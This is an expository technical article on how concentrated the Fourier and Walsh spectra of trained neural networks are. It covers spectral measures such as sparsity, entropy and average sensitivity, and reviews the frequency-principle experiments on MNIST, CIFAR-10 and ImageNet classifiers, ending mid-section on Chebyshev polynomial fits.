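# How concentrated the Fourier and Walsh spectra of neural networks trained on real tasks are

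## What the spectrum of a network is and how its spread is measured

A neural network computes a function that takes numbers encoding an input, such as a picture or a sentence, and returns a score or a label. Fourier analysis rewrites this function as a weighted sum of simple oscillating functions. The weights are called coefficients, and together they make up the function's spectrum. The spectrum holds the same information as the function, but it makes some properties easier to see than a list of outputs does, such as how abruptly the output changes and how short a formula could replace the network.

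To get a short formula, people explaining a network often keep only its largest coefficients. This works if a few coefficients carry nearly all the energy. O'Donnell (2021) notes in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that most functions do not have their spectrum concentrated on a small collection of terms. But networks trained on photographs or text are hardly typical functions, so we have to measure whether the energy in their coefficients is spread over few terms or many, and whether it lies only at low frequency and degree or also at high.

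### Waves for real inputs, parities for two-valued ones

Take first a function f of one real input x between 0 and 1. The waves are the sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles over the interval, and a complex exponential packs each sine together with its cosine:

f(x) = Σ c(k) · e^(2πikx), where c(k) = ∫ f(x) · e^(−2πikx) dx.

The sum runs over all whole numbers k, where k is the frequency. With many inputs, k becomes a list of whole numbers, one per input, each giving how fast the wave oscillates as that input changes. Computing a coefficient for every such list is impractical. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing just three frequencies per pixel (−1, 0 and 1) would give 3^784 coefficients, a number with 375 digits. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) therefore computes the transform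 along a single direction in the space of pictures, the one along which the training pictures vary most.

When every input has only two possible values, a different set of waves is more natural. Write the two values as +1 and −1. For any set S of inputs, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs in S; it equals −1 when an odd number of them are −1, and +1 otherwise. With n inputs there are 2^n sets, counting the empty set, whose parity is the constant 1. Every function of n two-valued inputs has exactly one expansion in these parities:

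f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x), where f̂(S) = average over all 2^n inputs of f(x) · χ_S(x).

The number f̂(S) is the Walsh coefficient of f on S, and its degree is the number of inputs in S. Computer scientists often call it a Fourier coefficient. Walsh coefficients are named after Joseph Walsh, and *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century* (Episkoposian, 2026) traces the subject back to his 1923 construction.

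O'Donnell's first example has two inputs and outputs −1 only when both inputs are −1. Its expansion is ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. The last coefficient is the average of the output times x₁x₂ over the four input pairs. The products are 1, −1, −1 and −1, so the average is −½. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) instead writes the inputs as 0 and 1, and recovers the parities by replacing each x with 2x − 1. Swapping which input value counts as +1 reverses the sign of the odd-degree coefficients but doesn't change their squares.

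The squares are what matter for measuring spread, because of Parseval's identity:

average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)².

The coefficient on the empty set is the mean of f, so the squares of all the other coefficients add up to the variance of f. The square of the coefficient on a set S is the spectral energy at S, which can be given as a share of the variance. In the two-input example, all four energies are ¼ and sum to 1, as they do for any function whose outputs are all +1 or −1.

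*A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (de Wolf, 2008) uses Parseval's identity to show that if a simpler function h keeps some terms of f and drops the rest, its mean squared error is the sum of the dropped energies. If h keeps the mean and 90% of the energy, it reproduces 90% of the variance. This share is the faithfulness, or R², of h. If f outputs only +1 and −1, the fraction of inputs on which the sign of h disagrees with f is at most the dropped energy, which here is at most a tenth.

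### One network, several spectra

All of this depends on the parities being orthonormal, meaning that the average of χ_S · χ_T is 1 when S and T are the same set and 0 when they differ. This proof requires the inputs to be independent and each input to be +1 exactly half the time. Inputs in both sets cancel because their squares are 1, so the product is the parity of the inputs in exactly one of the two sets. Because the inputs are independent, the average of that parity is the product of its inputs' averages, and each of those averages is 0 because each input is +1 half the time.

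Bias alone is easy to repair. O'Donnell replaces each input x by φ = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is its mean and σ its standard deviation, and builds the basis from products of the φ's. The repair changes the spectrum. Take the parity of two inputs, x₁x₂, whose energy under balanced inputs lies wholly at degree two. Now let each input be +1 with probability 0.9, so that μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. Substituting x = 0.8 + 0.6φ gives

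x₁x₂ = 0.64 + 0.48φ₁ + 0.48φ₂ + 0.36φ₁φ₂.

The variance is 0.59, and 78% of it now lies at degree one in the biased basis, although the function is the same as before. This is because x₂ is almost always +1, so x₁x₂ almost always equals x₁, which has degree one.

Experimenters who remove words or image patches from an input also have to make this choice. They hold one sentence or picture fixed and treat the model's output as a function of which parts they keep, called a mask function. The ordinary Walsh basis applies when they keep each part with probability one half. Keeping each part with probability 0.9 instead calls for the biased basis and typically gives a lower-degree spectrum. Each input has its own mask function, so one network has as many mask spectra as there are inputs to test it on.

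Input bits are also dependent in natural data, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If two bits are equal on every picture in a dataset, their product is constant on the data and the two single-bit parities are the same function, so the coefficients are no longer unique. An analyst can still build an orthonormal basis by taking the constant first, then the degree-one functions, then degree two and so on, subtracting from each function its projection onto the earlier ones. The order of the functions within a degree doesn't affect the energy at that degree, but it can change the individual coefficients and how many of them are large. A claim that a network is sparse on natural data must therefore state the basis, whereas a claim about energy by degree needs only the data distribution.

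Using uniform random bits as inputs instead keeps the mathematics simple, but it averages over inputs that mostly look like noise. A network that behaves simply on noise may not do so on photographs, and vice versa.

### Measures of spread

The first measure adds up the energy at each degree. A spectrum has low-degree concentration if most of its energy lies on parities of few inputs. That energy can still be spread over many parities, because 100 inputs have 166,751 parities of degree three or less, counting the constant.

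Sparsity is measured differently, by the smallest number of coefficients, of any degree, that together hold 90% of the energy. The threshold is arbitrary, but it means that a surrogate with that many terms can reach an R² of 0.9. Spectral entropy needs no threshold. It treats the coefficients' energy shares p as probabilities and is computed as −Σ p · log₂ p. A spectrum of N equal coefficients has entropy log₂ N, so 2 raised to the entropy gives an effective number of terms.

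Average sensitivity sounds unrelated to spectra at first. For a function f with outputs +1 and −1, it is the expected number of inputs whose single flip would change the output, starting from a random setting. To connect it with the coefficients, flip input i. Every parity that contains i changes sign and the others stay put, so the output changes by twice the sum of the terms whose sets contain i. That change has size 0 or 2. A quarter of its square is therefore 1 when the flip matters and 0 when it does not, and by Parseval's identity the average is

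probability that flipping input i changes f = Σ f̂(S)², over the sets S that contain i.

Now add these probabilities over all the inputs. A set with three members turns up three times in the total, once for each member, and in general a set S turns up |S| times, where |S| is its degree. So

average sensitivity = Σ |S| · f̂(S)².

Since the energies of f sum to 1, the right-hand side is the mean degree weighted by energy, with the constant term counted at degree zero. An experimenter can estimate this mean by flipping inputs and observing how the output changes, without computing any coefficients. The mean also limits how much energy f can have at high degrees. For example, a function with average sensitivity 2 has at most 10% of its energy above degree 20, because any more would push the mean above 2.

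A high average sensitivity is harder to interpret, because a small amount of energy at very high degree can raise it. A test that flips many inputs at once is less affected by that energy. O'Donnell proves that if flipping each input independently with probability δ changes the output with probability η, then at most about 3η of the energy lies above degree 1/δ.

Estimating the coefficients takes more computation. A Walsh coefficient is an average, so estimating it from m random inputs gives an error of roughly 1/√m, or about 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. That is accurate enough only for large coefficients. The errors also add up when the squared coefficients are summed. If the same 10,000 inputs were used to estimate all 166,751 coefficients up to degree three of a function with outputs +1 and −1, sampling noise alone would add about 17 to the sum of squares, whose true value is at most 1. Measuring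 the spectrum on large inputs therefore requires restricting the inputs, correcting for the noise or assuming in advance that few coefficients are large.

### Degree and sparsity are different properties

The table shows how much the measures can diverge, using four textbook functions of 101 balanced, independent inputs. Its values follow from formulas in O'Donnell and de Wolf. The last three columns give the number of terms needed for 90% of the variance, the spectral entropy and the average sensitivity.

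| Function | Where the variance lies | Terms for 90% | Entropy (bits) | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 101 bits | All at degree 101 | 1 | 0 | 101 |
| Majority of 101 bits | 64% at degree one, then a long tail | about 2 × 10^17 | about 22 | 8.0 |
| Conjunction of 10 of the bits | Degrees 1 to 10, centred on 5 | 921 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Random function | Centred on degrees 50 and 51 | about 10^30 | about 100 | about 50 |

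The parity of all the input bits is as sparse as a function can be, because a single Walsh term describes it completely. That term includes every bit, so it has the highest possible degree, and flipping any one bit changes the output.

Majority outputs whichever value more than half of the inputs take. Each of its 101 single-input coefficients is about 0.08, and together they hold close to 2/π of the energy, the limit as the number of inputs grows. At degree three, 166,650 coefficients of about 0.0008 each add another 11%. According to O'Donnell's asymptotic formula, the energy above degree k falls only like 1/√k, while the number of sets grows very quickly, which is why the count in the table is so large. Although most of majority's energy is at the lowest possible degree, no short list of coefficients reproduces the function well. Its average sensitivity grows with the square root of the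 number of inputs, even though the degree needed to capture 99% of the energy stays bounded. The entropy is 22 bits, or about four million effective terms, much smaller than the 90% count because entropy puts more weight on the 101 large coefficients.

A conjunction outputs 1 when k chosen bits all have the required values and 0 otherwise. The rule is simple to state, but its Walsh expansion has 2^k coefficients, all of size 2^−k. With k = 10, keeping half the coefficients captures only about half the variance. The average sensitivity in the table is for the version with outputs +1 and −1. It is tiny because ten bits rarely all take the required values, so the output is almost constant and nearly all the energy is in the constant term. But when the other coefficients are weighted by their share of the variance, their mean degree is 5. A detector for a rare class could look insensitive for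 the same reason, even if the part of its output that varies has a high degree.

De Wolf notes that each coefficient of a random function is approximately normally distributed with mean zero and variance 2^−n, so typical coefficients have size 2^(−n/2) and none stands out. Reaching 90% of the energy takes the largest coefficients, a little under half of all 2^n.

For functions with only two output values, degree can limit the number of terms. O'Donnell proves that if such a function has no nonzero coefficients above degree k, it depends on at most k · 2^(k−1) inputs, which caps the number of terms. Majority avoids this cap because it has a tail of nonzero coefficients at higher degrees. The cap doesn't apply to a network's raw score, which can take any real value. For example, the sum of a thousand inputs has degree one and a thousand equal coefficients.

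### Which frequency

Research on image networks uses "frequency" in two senses, and *Frequency Principle* (2019) separates them. Image frequency is how fast brightness varies from pixel to pixel within one picture, so a blank picture has only frequency zero and a sharp edge contributes high frequencies. Function frequency, which that paper calls response frequency, is how fast the network's output oscillates as its input changes. If a network has strong high function frequencies, a small change to a pixel can change its output a lot.

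A detector can multiply an image's pixels by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern and add up the results. It then responds to the highest image frequency, which is the finest texture a picture can contain. But its function frequency is low, because its output changes linearly as any one pixel brightens. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) notes that researchers have used the name "frequency principle" for findings about both kinds of frequency. A finding about one kind does not by itself imply anything about the other.

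Frequency is similarly ambiguous for two-valued inputs. Episkoposian distinguishes several frequency parameters for Walsh functions, including a function's position in a numerical ordering and its degree, which is the number of inputs in its parity. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, model every variable in a network as a string of bits, because computers store them that way, and measure complexity by degree. The choice of parameter matters when bits encode numbers. For a pixel with 256 brightness levels stored as eight bits, the parity of the first bit alone and the parity of the last bit alone both have degree one, but as the pixel goes from black to white, the first changes sign once and the second 255 times.

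## The frequency principle on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the summer of 2018, two groups independently reported that neural networks fit the slow variation in their training data before the fast variation. Zhi-Qin John Xu, Yaoyu Zhang and Yanyang Xiao named this the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) called it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Both names are still in use, and both refer to function frequency. The common description of trained networks as low-frequency functions comes largely from these papers and their sequels of 2018 and 2019.

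The claim is easiest to test on a network with a single input, because an ordinary Fourier transform then takes little compute. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so the order did not come from the waves' amplitudes. When the researchers shifted the trained network's weights by small random amounts, the high-frequency waves in its output degraded much more than the low-frequency ones.

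Images are harder to analyse because the full transform is infeasible to compute for MNIST digits, and even more so for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and airplanes, and each photograph has 3,072 colour values. The two groups found three ways around this problem.

### Projecting the pictures onto one direction

Xu and his co-authors looked at one direction in the space of images at a time. *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions* (Xu, 2018) gives the fullest description of the procedure. Xu subtracts the mean image from every image and finds the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. Each image gets a single number x, its position along that direction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network trains on whole images, and only the analysis uses x.

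For each frequency k, the label coefficient ŷ(k) is the average over all pictures of the label times e^(−2πikx). The same average with the network's output in place of the label gives ĥ(k). Because the positions x are unevenly spaced, this calls for a non-uniform version of the Fourier transform. At intervals during training the experimenter computes the relative error

Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − ŷ(k)| / |ŷ(k)|,

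which is 0 when the network matches the labels at frequency k and 1 when its output has no component there.

For the July 2018 paper, Xu, Zhang and Xiao trained two kinds of network on 10,000 pictures from each dataset: a dense network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and a convolutional one, which scans small filters across the picture. They trained the networks to predict the class as a single number from 0 to 9, minimising the mean squared error. In all four combinations of dataset and network, the relative error fell first at the low frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the class numbers are arbitrary, so the shape of the target function depends on the order in which the dataset lists the classes.

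Later versions removed this oddity by giving the network ten outputs, one per class, and training it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Xu did this on MNIST in November 2018. He and four co-authors did it on both datasets in *Frequency Principle*, using a dense network that reached 96% test accuracy on MNIST and a convolutional network that reached 98% training accuracy but only 72% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks again learned the low frequencies first, and the paper reports similar behaviour for other outputs and other directions.

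In each run, they tracked only the few frequencies where the label coefficients had clear peaks. They left out the rest because the transform treats the data as if it repeated end to end, which can distort the coefficients away from the peaks. The order also depended on the initial weights. Networks that started with large random weights still fitted their training data, but they showed no clear progression from low to high frequencies.

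### Splitting the labels into smooth and rough parts

A single direction might be unrepresentative, so *Frequency Principle* also uses a cruder method that covers all directions together. It replaces each picture's label with a weighted average of all the training labels, in which a picture at distance d gets weight e^(−d²/2δ). This Gaussian filter removes rapid variation, so the average is the smooth part of the label and the remainder is the rough part. Applying the same filter to the network's outputs gives a separate relative error for each part. A larger δ averages over a wider neighbourhood and leaves less in the smooth part.

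They ran this on a dense network for MNIST and on two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a small one and the standard 16-layer VGG16. Over a wide range of δ, the error fell much faster in the smooth part than in the rough part.

They also tested two other predictions. If a network learns the smooth part of the labels first, its output should approach that part early in training and move away again as it learns the rough part. The turning point should come later for a smaller δ, because the smooth part then contains more detail. Both predictions held, including in VGG16.

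The averages run only over pictures in the dataset, so the smooth part of a picture's label is the part it shares with the labels of pictures that resemble it pixel by pixel. If the pictures most similar to a handwritten 4 are 9s, its label has a large rough part. The experiment therefore shows that networks learn early the labels that similar pictures share, and learn the exceptions later. It can't resolve individual frequencies because it uses only two bands with a gradual cutoff between them.

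### Adding a wave to the labels

Rahaman and colleagues added high frequencies to the MNIST labels rather than looking for them in the real ones. They took the digits of two classes, labelled them 0 and 1, and added β · sin(k‖x‖) to each label, where ‖x‖ is the length of the picture as a vector of 784 pixel values. This wave spreads outward from the all-black picture, so it oscillates in every direction. They then trained the six-layer network on the altered labels and tested it on other pictures with clean labels.

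Low-frequency noise made the results worse, especially at larger amplitudes β. High-frequency noise hardly affected the best score the network reached. With high-frequency noise, the error on the clean labels fell early in training and then rose, as one would expect if the network learned the digits first and the added wave later. In an experiment that used the eigenfunctions of a kernel instead of sine waves, this error was lowest after the network had fitted the true labels but before it had fitted the noise.

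Xu and his co-authors objected that adding noise contaminates the labels, and that the test covered only one dense network trained with squared error. "High" is also relative here. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ‖x‖ is at most 28. At k = 0.5, one of the higher frequencies in the experiment, the wave as the paper defines it completes little more than two cycles over the whole possible range of ‖x‖. The method shows how readily a network learns a known wave, but not how much of that wave is in a network trained on ordinary labels.

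### Why low frequencies come first

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The loss is a sum of contributions from different frequencies, and so is the gradient. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu and his co-authors work out the contribution of frequency k for a network with one input and one layer of tanh units, each of which applies a smooth S-shaped curve to its input:

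size of gradient from frequency k ≈ A(k) · e^(−πk/(2|w|)) · F.

Here A(k) is the error that remains at frequency k, w is the weight on the unit's input, and F collects factors that matter less when w is small. The exponential comes from the shape of the S-curve. A small w stretches the curve so that it has very little high-frequency variation, and changing that unit's weights therefore does little to reduce a high-frequency error.

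If the errors at k = 1 and k = 2 are equal and F is ignored, the higher frequency contributes about a fifth as much to the gradient as the lower one when w = 1, less than a millionth as much when w = 0.1, and about 85% as much when w = 10. This fits the finding that the order is clear when initial weights are small and hard to see when they are large. However, a large enough error A(k) at a high frequency can outweigh the exponential.

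Many networks use ReLU units instead, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The sharp corner at zero has more high-frequency content than an S-curve, so the gradient falls off as a power of the frequency rather than exponentially. Rahaman and colleagues show that the power depends on direction. For a ReLU network with d inputs, the Fourier transform falls like 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but it can fall as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the flat boundaries where the network changes from one linear formula to another. A few directions chosen without regard to those boundaries would probably miss the slow ones.

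In *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019) extended the gradient argument to networks with many layers and inputs. They proved that, early in training with squared error, frequencies above η account for at most C/η^m of the change in the loss. The exponent m can be arbitrarily large for tanh units but is 1 for ReLU, and their theorems for later stages of training require smoother units than ReLU. Because the constant C depends on the training run, the theorem guarantees that this share eventually falls as η increases, but does not specify the frequency at which the fall begins.

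Another explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. In very wide networks this kernel stays almost fixed during training, so the error splits into separate patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each shrinks at its own rate. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that each pattern's eigenvalue sets this rate. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the patterns are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves, and those of low degree are easier to learn. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, derived the eigenvalue for each frequency in that setting.

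Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Later proofs cover some uneven distributions, as *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) recounts, but *Spectral methods* (2026) still describes the kernel explanation as holding only "for certain situations". The eigenfunctions on real pictures still have to be measured.

### What later work has added

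Recent theory has mostly made the principle's conditions more precise. In *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, Zhai (2025) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer on a sphere and found that the low-to-high order can reverse for some starting points and some distributions of the error. He concludes that the principle is "a tendency rather than a rule", which agrees with the role of A(k) in the gradient formula. The principle's originators worded it more strongly at first. In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao wrote that it always held in their experiments on synthetic functions and seemed intrinsic to how networks are optimised, though they noted the exception for large initial weights. In *Overview Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias in Deep Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Luo (2025) write only that networks "often" fit functions from low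 to high frequencies.

Several papers study models simple enough for exact statements. In the one-layer model of *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026), the highest frequency that training has resolved grows as the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling that frequency takes sixteen times as many steps. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) gives sufficient conditions under which a weighted sum of fixed functions, trained on two waves in separate runs, reaches a given relative error sooner on the lower-frequency wave. *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (2026) restates the principle so that a chosen mathematical operator determines which components count as low, which makes explicit that "low frequency first" is relative to a particular basis.

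*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that a noticeable high-frequency error often remains after the loss has nearly levelled off, and that the strength of the spectral bias depends heavily on the type of unit. A trained network can therefore have less high-frequency energy than its labels, by an amount that varies with its design.

*FreIE* (2025) repeats the experiment with a sum of sine waves and finds the same order in linear and nonlinear time-series models. This supports the principle beyond images but adds no evidence about MNIST or CIFAR-10. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) had already noted in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that the evidence came mainly from theoretical models and simplified experiments, and they developed measurements for modern image classifiers.

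### From the order of learning to the finished spectrum

None of the three methods measures the share of a trained network's energy that lies at high frequencies. The projection and filtering methods report relative errors, which divide out the amount of energy at the frequencies being compared. If the high-frequency part holds 1% of the label energy and the network's relative error there is 0.5, the squared error in that part is 0.25% of the label energy. If it held half the label energy, the same relative error would mean a squared error of 12.5%. A plot of relative error against training time would look the same in both cases.

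Once a network's outputs equal the labels on every training picture, every Fourier coefficient computed from those pictures equals the corresponding coefficient of the labels, regardless of the order in which the network learned them. Any lasting effect of the bias toward learning low frequencies first must therefore be in the network's outputs on other inputs.

Xu et al. computed Fourier amplitudes for trained networks on the training and test images together, the closest they came to measuring a trained network's spectrum. Along the first principal component, the networks' outputs reproduced the dominant low frequencies of the labels on both datasets. But the labels were mostly low-frequency in every direction they examined, so a network that classified most images correctly would give the same result.

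They contrast this with the parity of ten two-valued inputs, whose energy lies at high frequency. A network trained on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs, chosen at random, ended with a spectrum that was wrong at almost all frequencies. Sparse samples of a high-frequency function can look like samples of a lower-frequency one, and the network learned the lower-frequency function first.

Amplitudes along one direction are also hard to convert into energy. The coefficient at frequency k averages the outputs of all pictures that share a position x, so variation in the other directions cancels out. If a network gave 1 to half the pictures at every position and 0 to the other half, it would look as flat along x as a network that always gave 0.5, however much it varied in other directions. Pictures also bunch together at some positions, so even a constant output would have nonzero amplitudes at low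 frequencies. With 10,000 pictures and a label that is 1 for a tenth of them, sampling error alone gives each coefficient an uncertainty of about 0.003, which can hide many small coefficients at high frequencies.

A function can also vary slowly across pixel space but quickly along the data. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this by bending an interval into a flower-shaped curve in the plane and training a network to reproduce waves along it. The network learned high-frequency waves more easily when the flower had more petals. Because the curve swings in and out, a function that varies fairly slowly across the plane can oscillate quickly along the curve. If photographs lie on a similarly folded surface, a network's output may have low frequency in pixel space and still change quickly from one realistic picture to the next.

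One of their experiments did examine a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the 20-layer ResNet-20, but without a Fourier transform. For each class, they took training pictures from that class and pictures from other classes, altered until the network assigned them to it. They searched for a path between every pair along which the network's answer stayed the same. They always found one, and on average it was only 3% longer than the straight line. This suggests that the network has few isolated pockets of one class inside another, as a low-frequency function should. But the search bends each path to avoid boundaries, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary path would cross one, or how much energy the crossings carry.

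The number of large coefficients is even harder to determine, because the experimenters tracked only a few peaks along a single line through a frequency space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A low-frequency function can still spread its energy over many coefficients, as can a low-degree one. For example, a sum of 784 one-cycle sine waves, one for each pixel of an MNIST picture, has all its energy at the lowest nonzero frequency, divided equally among 784 terms.

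## Function frequency in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues set out to measure how much high-frequency variation a classifier keeps after training, which the frequency-principle experiments had not measured. They used sixteen larger networks of the kinds image researchers were using at the time. Six were convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and ten were for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

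Researchers have used two methods to study function frequency in image classifiers. One adds a wave to the training labels and tests whether the network learns it, which takes a new training run for every wave. The other computes a Fourier transform of a trained network's outputs along straight lines between test images.

### Adding a wave to ten-class labels

Rahaman and colleagues had added waves to the labels of two MNIST digits. To extend the idea to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used label smoothing, which takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes. If y is the usual label, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others, the smoothed label of a picture X is

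ȳ = (1 − S(X)) · y + S(X)/10.

Ordinary label smoothing sets S to a small constant. Here it is a wave,

S(X) = α · (1 + sin(2πf(‖X‖ − m))),

where m is the average picture length ‖X‖ in the dataset, f is the frequency, and α is at most ½ so that S stays between 0 and 1.

During training, they tracked the loss on held-out pictures with both clean and smoothed labels. When a network begins to reproduce the wave, its loss on the smoothed labels keeps falling while its loss on the clean labels stalls or rises. They scored each network by the lowest difference between the two losses during training. A higher score means the network fits that wave more readily.

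All six networks learned slow waves sooner than fast ones. They fitted the slowest almost immediately and never fitted the fastest in 250 passes through the data. The frequencies ran from 0 to 0.1 cycles per unit of length. Each picture's 3,072 colour values were rescaled to have a standard deviation of about 1, so a typical picture has a length of about √3072, or 55. Even the fastest wave therefore completes only five or six cycles between the origin and a typical picture.

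Wider networks learned a wave of frequency 0.039 more readily than narrow ones, and a stronger penalty on large weights delayed the learning of high frequencies. At frequency 0.04, the three networks with the lowest test accuracy failed to fit the wave. These results show that large networks trained with the usual classification loss also learn low frequencies before high ones. But like the original method, the experiments do not measure the waves in a network trained on ordinary labels.

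### Spectra along lines between test pictures

A line between two pictures reduces the network to a function of one variable, whose Fourier transform is cheap to compute. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues evaluated each network on evenly spaced blends of two test pictures, (1 − λ)X₀ + λX₁, with λ running from 0 to 1. At every point the network gives a probability for each class. For class m and frequency f, the coefficient is

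Ŷ_f[m] = Σ ŷ_t[m] · e^(−2πift),

where t numbers the points along the line and ŷ_t[m] is the probability of class m at point t. They averaged the magnitudes of these coefficients over the classes and computed the share of the total magnitude that lies above f = 0.05. They then averaged this share over many lines.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 6 convolutional | 3 ResNets, 5 vision transformers, 2 CoAtNets |
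| Test accuracy | 89.4% to 95.8% | 64.3% to 81.7% |
| Lines within a class | 2,000 (200 per class) | 50,000 (50 per class) |
| Lines between classes | 9,000 (200 per pair of classes) | 1,000 |
| Distance between neighbouring points | 1 | 7 |

Most lines had 50 to 100 points, which fits the spacing, because two random pictures are about 78 units apart in CIFAR-10 and about 550 in ImageNet. A frequency of 0.05 is one cycle every 20 points, so on a line of 80 points, "high frequency" means anything above four cycles, up to the maximum of 40 that the points can resolve. The researchers say that the exact threshold does not affect their qualitative results.

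During training on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share rose along lines between classes and fell along lines within a class. Among trained networks, the more accurate ones had a higher share between classes and a lower share within them.

Changes to training that raised accuracy also widened this gap. The researchers tried more training pictures, data augmentation (adding altered copies of the pictures), and self-distillation (training a new network to reproduce the outputs of an earlier one with the same design). With more pictures or self-distillation, the share fell within classes and rose only slightly between them. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels, widened the gap when the blending was mild, but strong blending narrowed it and reduced accuracy.

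The gap also widened during training in all ten ImageNet networks. The between-class share rose, while the within-class share fell in some networks, such as the ResNets, and rose more slowly in others, including the two CoAtNets, which combine convolution with the attention mechanism of transformers. A likely reason for the weaker pattern is that ImageNet classes are more varied. In ResNet-50, the ten classes with the highest within-class share were more diverse than the ten with the lowest, according to a published score of how typical each picture is. Most of the other networks showed the same relation, but the CoAtNets did not.

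Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that a good classifier varies slowly inside each class and changes sharply between classes. If so, a trained network is well described as a low-frequency function only away from its decision boundaries.

### Why a sharp boundary needs high frequencies

Suppose that a network's score along a line is −1 on the first half, where it chooses one class, and +1 on the second half, where it chooses another. With the line rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Fourier coefficient at frequency k is

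c(k) = −∫₀^(1/2) e^(−2πikx) dx + ∫_(1/2)^1 e^(−2πikx) dx.

This equals 2i/(πk) when k is odd and 0 when k is even and nonzero. For each odd k, the frequencies k and −k together hold an energy of 8/(π²k²), which is 81% of the total at k = 1, 9% at k = 3 and 3% at k = 5. The frequencies k = 1 and k = 3, with their negatives, therefore hold 90% of the energy. The energy above frequency K falls only as about 0.4/K, so reaching 99% takes every odd frequency up to 41.

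The slow decay comes from the jump. Slow waves change gradually, so no sum of a few of them can go from −1 to +1 over a very short distance. A jump of height h contributes a term of size h/(2πk) to the coefficient at k, wherever on the line it occurs. More jumps can make the coefficients larger or smaller, but the tail still falls no faster than 1/k. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) make the same point about networks in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*: the tail's decay rate depends on whether the function has sharp transitions, not on how many it has.

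A network's output is continuous, so a transition between classes has some width w. The transition's Fourier coefficients fall like 1/k up to a frequency of roughly 1/w and faster beyond that. The width depends partly on the network's confidence. Classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Multiplying every raw score by ten leaves the predicted class the same at every point but makes the transition in the probabilities about ten times narrower. A network can therefore gain high-frequency energy without moving any of its boundaries.

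### Limits of the line measurements

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues add up magnitudes, which gives the high-frequency tail much more weight than adding up energies would. Excluding the constant term, a class probability that jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint of an 80-point line has 49% of its magnitude but only 10% of its energy above their threshold. Faithfulness depends on energy, so a high-frequency share of one half by magnitude does not mean that a surrogate built from the low frequencies would miss half the variance.

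The transform also treats each line as if it repeated end to end. On a line between classes, the probability of a class is near 1 at one end and near 0 at the other, so the repetition creates a jump even if the network's output changes gradually. For a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1, the same calculation puts 54% of the magnitude above the threshold, slightly more than for the abrupt step. Counting the constant term lowers both percentages, but the linear rise still has the higher one. In this simple case, the share as the paper defines it cannot distinguish a sharp boundary from a gentle slope.

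The researchers checked their measure on functions with known frequencies, using the wavy labels in place of a network's outputs, and the share rose with the wave's frequency, as it should. But they ran this check only on lines within a class, where the label is the same at both ends apart from the wave. The result for lines between classes is therefore weaker evidence of sharp boundaries than it appears.

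Part of the within-class result also follows from accuracy. If errors on the two end pictures are independent, about a fifth of the within-class lines have at least one misclassified end for a network with 89.4% accuracy, compared with about a twelfth for a network with 95.8% accuracy. Nearly all such lines must cross a boundary, which raises their high-frequency share. The less accurate network would therefore have a higher average share even if both networks were equally smooth wherever they classified correctly.

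Finally, the images along a straight line between two photographs don't look like natural photographs. The midpoint between a frog and an airplane looks like a double exposure, and training without Mixup includes no images like it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work use image generators to construct more natural paths.

### Effective degree

Polynomials avoid the problem of the repeated line, because a straight ramp is a polynomial of degree one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, draw lines between pairs of pictures and fit a polynomial to the network's output along each. They build it from Chebyshev polynomials, which start with T₀(x) = 1 and T₁(x) = x and continue by the rule

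T_(k+1)(x) = 2x · T_k(x) − T_(k−1)(x).

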